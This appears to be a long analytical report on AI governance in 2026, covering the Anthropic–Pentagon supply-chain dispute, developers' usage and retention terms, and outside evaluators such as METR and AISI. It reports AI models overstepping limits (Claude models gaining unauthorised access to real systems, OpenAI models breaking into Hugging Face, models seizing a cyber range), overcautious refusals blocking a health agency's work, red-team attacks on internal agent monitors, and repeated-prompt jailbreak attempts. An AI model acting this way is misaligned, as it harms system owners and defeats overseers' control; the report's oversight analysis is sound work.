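Henderson read the same list as a description of "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, fears that this turns ordinary licensing terms into grounds for exclusion.

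Henderson's reading seems better. "Or otherwise" usually extends a list to similar things, and a published contract term is an odd thing to list with sabotage. The majority could answer that losing a function in combat harms soldiers just as much when the supplier's motives are honest. That risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to avoid such a supplier, but it can do so without a law against sabotage.

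The two courts interpreted different statutes, so both could be right about the definitions. They conflict more directly over the Constitution. Lin found unlawful retaliation, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit on his authority under the 2018 act "or the Constitution".

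On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under § 4713 but not under § 3252, and cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott.

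### OpenAI's agreement for classified systems

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Anthropic had rejected the phrase "all lawful purposes".

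OpenAI also listed three "red lines", saying the military may not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that these limits are rooted in existing regulations and Pentagon policies, and that the weapons limit applies where law or policy already requires human control. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare had no such condition.

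The wording on weapons therefore adds little to existing rules, except that breaking those rules also becomes a breach of contract. On surveillance, OpenAI secured a more specific restriction, which according to CDO Magazine (2026) requires intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency to have a separate contract before they can use the models.

The more important difference is in enforcement.

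| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company monitor use? | No; it sees neither the prompts nor the risk scores | Yes; it runs its own classifiers |
| Can it change the safeguards later? | Only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon must approve | Yes; it keeps "full discretion" over them |
| Where can the model run? | On Pentagon systems, through partner platforms | Only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones |
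| What enforces the limits? | The contract, plus any refusals trained into the model | The contract, classifiers and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. This is plausible for technical controls, but classifiers still can't determine whether a user has permission. An analyst might ask a model to match names to a list of phone locations, and the text may not show whether the people are Americans or whether a court has approved the search. Keeping the model in the cloud makes it hard to use in a drone that must work without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for people to approve.

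Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff, which The Information later published and Lin's ruling describes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms and said Anthropic should not receive the label.

The agreement also weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had feared that a supplier could interfere with its model during an operation. Anthropic had no way to do this, while OpenAI kept control of safeguards that run alongside its model. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had accepted the principle of allowing all lawful uses. If so, the dispute was more about principle and trust than technical risk.

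### Limits the developer cannot see anyone break

Anthropic could not look for forbidden uses of Claude Gov or close the accounts responsible for them. If an analyst used the model to build files on thousands of Americans, a monitor would give the prompts a risk score, but the score would stay with the government and the monitor could not stop the analyst. Anthropic would find out only if someone told it. It could then complain, sue or decline to supply the next model, but it could not switch off the one already in use.

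Asking questions was therefore one of the few ways Anthropic could learn how the military used Claude, and Michael held even this against the company. He cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a software supplier about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

Refusals trained into a model stay with it wherever it runs, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could be much more serious, so the Pentagon has good reason to insist that developers disclose any refusals they train into military models.

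### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If suppliers may set their own moral conditions on military technology, another company could forbid its use in defence of an ally that Congress has promised to protect. No commander should have to call a supplier for permission during an attack, but Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

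In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer argues that a company should not supply technology that missions depend on while keeping control over its lawful uses. This concern had some basis here, because Claude was then the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*.

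Anthropic can reply that it was declining only some business. It said in advance what it would not sell, so the Pentagon could plan around the limits or buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. A developer also knows its model's failures better than most customers do. A manufacturer that thinks a parachute will fail above a certain weight should refuse to certify it for heavier loads, even if using it that way is legal.

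The surveillance limit needs a different defence, because Anthropic's main worry was that Claude would be too effective at surveillance. By setting this limit, the company substituted its judgement for that of Congress, which could have banned the practice and had not. But under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and if the work is classified, the people affected may never learn enough to challenge the decision. A contractual limit gives some protection until Congress acts.

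The limit is weak protection, though. Anthropic could not detect violations, a future chief executive could drop the limit, and the Pentagon found another supplier the same day. If mass surveillance with AI is dangerous enough to prohibit, a statute should prohibit it for every agency and supplier.

None of this required the government to punish Anthropic. The government can decide what its forces do while a company decides what it sells. If they can't agree, the usual remedy is to end the contract, which Lin emphasised the Pentagon was free to do. The government's best reason for going further was that Claude could still enter its systems through other contractors' products. But Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo.

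The September ruling nevertheless gives the Pentagon a strong position in its next negotiation, because a supplier that insists on a limit may now lose its place in other companies' military products as well as its own contract. OpenAI's red lines are safer for now because the Pentagon has agreed to them, but on the majority's reading, a later secretary could end that safety by deciding the red lines were unreasonable.

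## What business customers are told, bound to and exposed to

The Pentagon could try to negotiate its own terms for Claude, but most businesses accept the standard terms online. They then sell products to customers who may never read those terms.

Larkfield, an invented company with 60 employees in Ohio, sells two products to hospitals. Its triage tool reads patients' test results and suggests who should see a doctor first. Its device checker looks for security flaws in equipment such as infusion pumps. Both products send their requests to Claude Fable 5.2.

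### What Larkfield can find out

Larkfield learns from the system card how the model performed in tests, which dangerous abilities Anthropic found and which subjects the safeguards cover. It can therefore expect the safeguards to interrupt its device checker, but it can't predict how often. The rate Anthropic publishes is an average across all kinds of users, so Larkfield has to test a sample of its own requests and repeat the test when Anthropic adjusts a classifier.

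*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), a note by the research company Forrester, points out that customers depend on these safeguards but do not operate them. Anthropic decides what the safeguards block and how sensitive they are. Forrester advises businesses to add their own controls for anything they need to detect or prevent.

The hospitals know even less. Any software supplier can switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, so a hospital may be using one it never assessed. Forrester recommends that buyers require suppliers to disclose which models they use and how data reaches them. Larkfield can answer those questions, but if a hospital asks how reliable the safeguards are, Larkfield can do little more than forward the system card. European Union law requires developers to give some technical information to firms that build on their models.

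### Who answers for a breach

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Larkfield and its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy and its rules on supported regions. Larkfield is responsible for all activity under its account. It must also warn users that the model's factual statements may be wrong and need checking.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* adds requirements for "high-risk" uses, which include interpreting test results and setting triage priority. Before anyone relies on a recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it. Someone must also tell the patient that AI helped produce it, but doesn't have to name the model. Larkfield has no staff on the ward, so it has to put both duties into its contracts with hospitals. These requirements would not apply if the tool only summarised records for a doctor, because the policy exempts summaries that aren't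 themselves the recommendation.

If a technician at one hospital uses the device checker to attack pumps at another, Anthropic can suspend Larkfield's access, as it can for a violation by any of Larkfield's users. If the second hospital sues Anthropic, Larkfield has to defend the case and pay the judgment, except where the claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach. The contract's limit on liability does not apply to this duty. Larkfield could try to recover the money from the technician's hospital, but only if its contract with that hospital allows it.

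Larkfield gets much less protection in return. Suppose the triage tool ranks a very sick patient too low, a doctor approves the ranking, and the family sues Larkfield. Anthropic promises to defend customers only against intellectual-property claims, and it gives no warranty that the model's answers are accurate. Even if Larkfield could prove that Anthropic had broken the contract, it could recover no more than the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. If those fees were $200,000 and the judgment was $3 million, Larkfield or its insurer would have to pay at least $2.8 million.

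Making Larkfield responsible for deliberate misuse is reasonable, since it can choose and supervise its users and Anthropic cannot. Holding it responsible is harder to defend when nobody intended the breach. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that their AI agents follow the policy, yet in July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If the device checker accessed another hospital's network without being told to, Larkfield could be in breach because of behaviour it had not requested and Anthropic had failed to train out.

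### The three companies' rules compared

Switching to another developer would change what Larkfield may do. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) dates from 20 November. Google has a general list of rules, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), and separate terms for developers, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
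| Security work | Allowed on systems the user owns or has permission to test | Bans breaking into others' systems and "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Bans malware, phishing and interference with others' services |
| Biology | Bans biological weapons, and making agents deadlier, more contagious or harder to detect | Bans developing weapons, including biological ones | Bans helping with illegal activity, such as instructions for making regulated substances |
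| Medical decisions | A qualified person reviews them, and the patient is told about the AI | A licensed professional takes part in tailored advice, and a person reviews high-stakes actions | No clinical practice or medical advice through the Gemini API |
| Passing on access | Resale only with Anthropic's approval | Approval needed for services that let others use the models directly | The developer answers for what others do with content it shares |

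The rules on medicine differ most. Larkfield could build its triage tool on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models if it arranged for human review, but it could not use the Gemini API. Google's ban also covers anything that needs clearance from a medical-device regulator. The Gemini API's terms do not apply to Google's separate cloud platform, where Larkfield might be allowed to build the tool.

Anthropic's rule on security work is the most useful to the device checker because it defines what counts as permission. A classifier may still block a test that the policy allows, because it cannot verify the hospital's consent. Anthropic accepts that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the policy.

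Anthropic also excludes customers because of who owns them. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region, such as China. Anthropic's reason is that governments in these regions can compel companies to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. The usage policy forbids customers to give these organisations access, so Larkfield could not offer its Claude-based products to a hospital group in Singapore with a majority Chinese owner. Larkfield therefore needs to know who owns its customers as well as where they are. Google requires developers to keep their apps within its available regions, while OpenAI sets its country restrictions separately from its usage policies.

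All three companies can make exceptions, but a small firm has no right to one. Anthropic may adapt its limits for some government customers, OpenAI may approve a particular partner and use, and Google may allow a prohibited use whose public benefits substantially outweigh its harms.

### Detection, suspension and appeal

Anthropic can ask Larkfield to verify its identity and explain how it uses the model. Automated systems then check the traffic for violations. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, Google combines such systems with human review, and it logs paying developers' prompts and answers for a limited period to detect abuse. OpenAI also monitors use and may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

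If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end the customer's access. The terms let Anthropic suspend a customer on a reasonable belief, without proof, and require only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice. One user's behaviour could therefore take both products of a company like Larkfield offline at every hospital. Such a company would be wise to give each user a separate identity within its own system, so that it can quickly find and block the person responsible.

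Google and OpenAI offer appeals against enforcement decisions. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no special appeal against a suspension, only a general procedure for disputes. Under that procedure, Larkfield would have to send a notice and wait up to 45 days for an informal solution before it could go to arbitration in San Francisco, and it might have lost its customers by then. None of the three companies' policies gives figures on how many businesses lose access or win an appeal, so Larkfield can't use them to estimate this risk.

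Some of the misuse Anthropic looks for comes from outsiders who have broken into honest customers' accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that recent cases included stolen business credentials, along with fraud and sophisticated cyberattacks. Larkfield is responsible for activity under its account and must promptly report a suspected theft. Monitoring can therefore protect Larkfield too, because a thief using its password would look like a paying customer until the pattern of requests changed.

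### The 30-day retention rule

Before June 2026, some business customers had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping both for 30 days. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, this overrides any earlier promise of zero retention for these models. The rule also applies when customers use the models through other companies' cloud platforms.

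Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a tamper-proof log records their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

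Customers with duties of confidentiality were still unhappy. Only certain people may see a law firm's privileged documents, a bank's inside information or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among them. A business that stores data with another company may also have to notify its own customers and change their contracts. Even Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026).

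Larkfield has a further difficulty because it handles patient data. Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, it needs a contract called a business associate agreement with any supplier that processes this data on its behalf. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* sets out which arrangements qualify. These are the main choices for a product that connects directly to Anthropic:

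| Connection to Claude | Does the agreement cover patient data? | Can it use Fable? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, with zero retention | Yes | No, unless Anthropic makes an exception |
| Regular, with 30-day retention | No | Yes |
| HIPAA-ready, with 30-day retention | Yes | Yes |

Larkfield can therefore use Fable for triage, but only through the HIPAA-ready connection. An engineer who turned on retention in the regular connection would get access to Fable but lose the agreement's protection for patient data.

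In August Anthropic called data retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, though it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes that admission and reports OpenAI's announcement of a competing system. OpenAI planned to look for patterns across conversations without seeing the text. The customer could keep the data, or OpenAI could store it encrypted with keys the customer controlled, and OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal.

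In September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. A customer can keep the data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse it there and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now store prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, says the system is in public beta.

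The new system still stores data for a time, which was the essential part of Anthropic's security argument. But if automated monitoring works as well when the customer holds the data, the June rule was more intrusive than necessary. Under the new system, however, a dishonest customer would receive the warnings about its own behaviour. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and other enforcement still apply to that customer, but Anthropic's reviewers may lose a chance to find out what the customer was trying to do.

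Anthropic restored zero retention on the Fable models for some customers while it introduced the new system. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to customers' "own internal business applications". Larkfield sells its products to others, so it would need separate terms from Anthropic to offer zero retention to hospitals.

### Blocked work and late access

Restricted release hurts Larkfield's device checker most. The checker usually has to search compiled programs, because pump manufacturers rarely give out their source code, and Fable's safeguards redirect requests for such searches. Larkfield can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but the checker would then depend on a permission that Anthropic can withdraw.

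A competitor may already have better access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave several large security companies early or less restricted models, and some of them can sell hospitals a service like Larkfield's. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's analysis of the June order by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, argues that a government review does not usually change who is ahead, because everyone waits together. The delay becomes a competitive problem when a rival is a "trusted partner" or when a business urgently needs something in the new model. If the delayed model fixes a known bug, for example, customers may have to live with that bug for another month, and a small company may have to take engineers off other work to get around it.

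### When a model disappears overnight

The June export-control order took Fable 5 offline within hours, but a company that could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 could keep working. If Larkfield had tested its triage tool only with Fable, it would have had to choose that evening between running the tool on an untested model and going without it.

Anthropic's current terms leave nearly all the cost of such a shutdown with the customer. Anthropic may suspend service, or end the contract immediately, if it reasonably believes the law prohibits providing the service. It must make reasonable efforts to notify customers and to resume service when it can, but it has "no liability" for their losses. Another clause excuses both sides from failures beyond their reasonable control. Anthropic can also suspend service if providing it becomes materially more expensive or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off.

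A developer can't reasonably promise to keep supplying a model that the government has ordered it to withdraw. But if Larkfield promised hospitals that its tool would always work, its contract with Anthropic does not excuse it. Legion LegalTech sued the government over the June shutdown, and under terms like these it could have claimed little from Anthropic.

Hayes and colleagues advise companies to find out which models their products depend on and to avoid promising features that depend on having an unreleased model the day it launches. They also recommend writing customer contracts that allow for delays and building products that can switch to another model. Forrester suggests using contract renewals to ask suppliers for a 12-to-24-month plan for their use of Mythos-class models.

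Being able to switch is the most valuable of these precautions, but it takes more than compatible software. If Larkfield moved its triage tool to the Gemini API in an emergency, it would break Google's rule on clinical use. A different model may also rank the same patients differently. Larkfield would need to choose a replacement in advance, check its terms, sign any agreement on patient data and test it on past cases.

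### Running a downloaded model

Larkfield could download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where nobody could suddenly switch it off remotely. Patient data would stay on those computers, and no outside classifier would block the device checker.

A developer that releases a model's weights may still restrict the model's use through a licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in 2025, forbids using them to practise medicine without authorisation or to create malware. A company that distributes a Llama 4 model, or a product containing one, must include a copy of the licence. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

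As with any downloaded model, Meta cannot see or block a breach. If a Larkfield customer obtained a copy and used it to write ransomware, Meta would have to learn about it from someone else, then identify the user and sue.

Larkfield would also have to secure the computers, watch for stolen passwords and decide which requests to block, all of which Anthropic does now. The downloadable model might also be weaker than Fable. For the triage tool, Larkfield could reasonably keep Fable as the main model and a tested open-weight model in reserve.

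## What outside evaluators and employees may disclose

A business like Larkfield has to take most of a system card on trust, but outside evaluators can check parts of it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, where its staff saw unpublished data and documents. METR needed the companies' permission for this access, and the companies also had a say in what it published afterwards.

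Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to financial independence than to operational independence. It took no payment for its largest assessment of Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. But evaluators need a developer's cooperation to study an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes one report can decline to host the next assessment.

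Evaluators also agree to keep some information secret. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know which company is developing an unreleased model or what the model can do, including anything dangerous, and they refer to the model by a codename.

### How much an evaluator can see

In their January paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities.

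| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator sees all the internals and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

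The access level affects how far a reassuring result can be trusted. If a model fails to write an exploit in a black-box test, it may lack the ability, or a safeguard may have hidden it. An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning, or use a version without refusals, has a better chance of telling which. Retraining the model can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not reveal. But deeper access exposes more secrets. Even the word probabilities at AL2 can help someone work out a model's size and design.

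These levels describe tests of a model, but some risks depend on how a company uses its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. In the first trial, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

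Evaluators who work on site may still have limited access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or get direct access to the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

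### What an evaluator may publish

The September paper lists four options for telling the public about an embedded assessment. To see how they differ, suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring system misses a third of the dangerous actions in a test.

| Option | What the public would learn in this invented case |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that the assessment took place |
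| A statement that it occurred | That an evaluator examined the company |
| A summary report | That the monitoring has serious gaps |
| A detailed report | That it missed a third of the actions, how the evaluator tested it and how far to trust the result |

A summary can state a verdict with little or no evidence, so readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty, and other researchers can't look for mistakes. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend detailed reports at least every three months.

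They would let the developer read each report before publication and remove sensitive information, but only on narrowly defined grounds. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the company could not delete a finding because it was embarrassing. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any deletion affected the conclusions. The definition of "sensitive" is crucial because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. If a company may remove anything that is not already public, it can block almost any finding. In the invented case, it could remove the fact that the system missed a third of the actions.

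METR had already worked under a similar arrangement in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they could not edit its report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

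### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November METR could not give that assurance. From 12 August to 29 October it had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The answer matters outside the company because, if AI helps build better AI, dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than developers and governments expect.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

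METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

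Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure. Lorica reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute.

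METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can assess the spread of benchmark estimates themselves, but they cannot assess much of the other evidence.

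METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Besides the notice, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other important gaps where they occurred. This is much better than silent deletion, because readers know roughly where evidence is missing. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. It also warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

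AP (2026) summarised the main conclusion as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic announced closer cooperation on 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The November report shows that evidence may go unpublished even when a company doesn't block publication. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing, but it removed most of what METR considered most informative.

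### Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements about the acceleration. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

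METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement accurately described the central estimate, but did not show how close that estimate was to two or how unsure Anthropic was.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models"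 and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

This episode is the best evidence for giving evaluators access to private documents, since an outsider with only the August report could not have found the difference. Anthropic could have redacted the unflattering comparison from METR's review because it drew on non-public wording, but it let METR publish it. That makes it less likely that Anthropic made the redactions it did simply to avoid embarrassment, though it doesn't show that each was necessary.

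### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who have less control over their own position than evaluators do. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

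The three then sent a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals would discourage staff from openly disagreeing about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the company called the matter a "significant breach of trust".

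Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter says he carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

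Both sides could be telling the truth about Korbak. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator could still send it a document through a forbidden channel, or share something it is not allowed to see. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. The Journal did not name the organisation that allegedly received it. Korbak's account suggests that METR was the recipient in his case, but does not establish that all three dismissals involved the same recipient or the same conduct. It is unclear whether the disclosures harmed anyone.

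OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel investigation, especially if they would reveal the information it was trying to protect. But employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't easily avoid doing the same, and their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. That would weaken the embedded assessments that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised to host. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, and through which channels, would protect both OpenAI's secrets and its employees.

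Whistleblower law may offer the three researchers limited help. If they worked in California, two state laws could apply. The frontier AI law protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager. A private nonprofit such as METR is not an eligible recipient under either law, so a disclosure to METR alone would probably not qualify. The researchers would have a better case if they had first raised a protected concern inside OpenAI and could show that the company dismissed them for it.

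### A government evaluator

The UK's AISI is part of a government department, so it does not need a developer's money or goodwill to survive. On 1 December, it published results on OpenAI's strongest models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. Zero Energy imitates a company's network. Both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

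The network was hardened, and AISI had not planted a way to break in. Both models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten AISI's smaller, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

AISI also disclosed conditions that made the test easier. The models' safeguards were off, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show how the public version of Astra would respond to a criminal, how well either model would do against an alert security team, or whether the models would always have succeeded without the extra access. Still, AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. This independent support is useful because OpenAI's own published evidence for Astra's rating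 was thin, but it came almost three months after OpenAI released Astra.

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers, who answer to Parliament, have ultimate authority over what it publishes. This removes the commercial pressure on an evaluator but adds political and diplomatic pressure. A minister might want to protect an intelligence source or avoid offending a company that plans to invest in Britain. AISI also relies on developers for early access, which another government can interrupt, as the US order against Anthropic did in June. A government evaluator is not necessarily more open than a private one. US officials have not disclosed their own test results on Fable 5.

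### Whether someone else should review redactions

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. According to Cotra, nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator cannot simply certify that a company has met a standard, and other scientists need enough evidence to reach their own conclusions. Publishing the evidence would also show competitors which safety methods work, in enough detail to try them, and help the public tell a rigorous evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company it was evaluating.

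Publishing everything would sometimes be dangerous. A report on Astra that included a working exploit would help attackers, whether or not it also embarrassed OpenAI. Disclosing trade secrets mainly harms the company that owns them, and a company that expects to lose them will admit fewer evaluators. Anthropic's redactions involve both kinds of harm. A method that greatly speeds up AI research is commercially valuable, but publishing it could also help every developer advance its models faster, including developers with weak safeguards. Cotra accepts that some redaction is necessary. Even METR's detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in described the investigators' methods without publishing their prompts or code.

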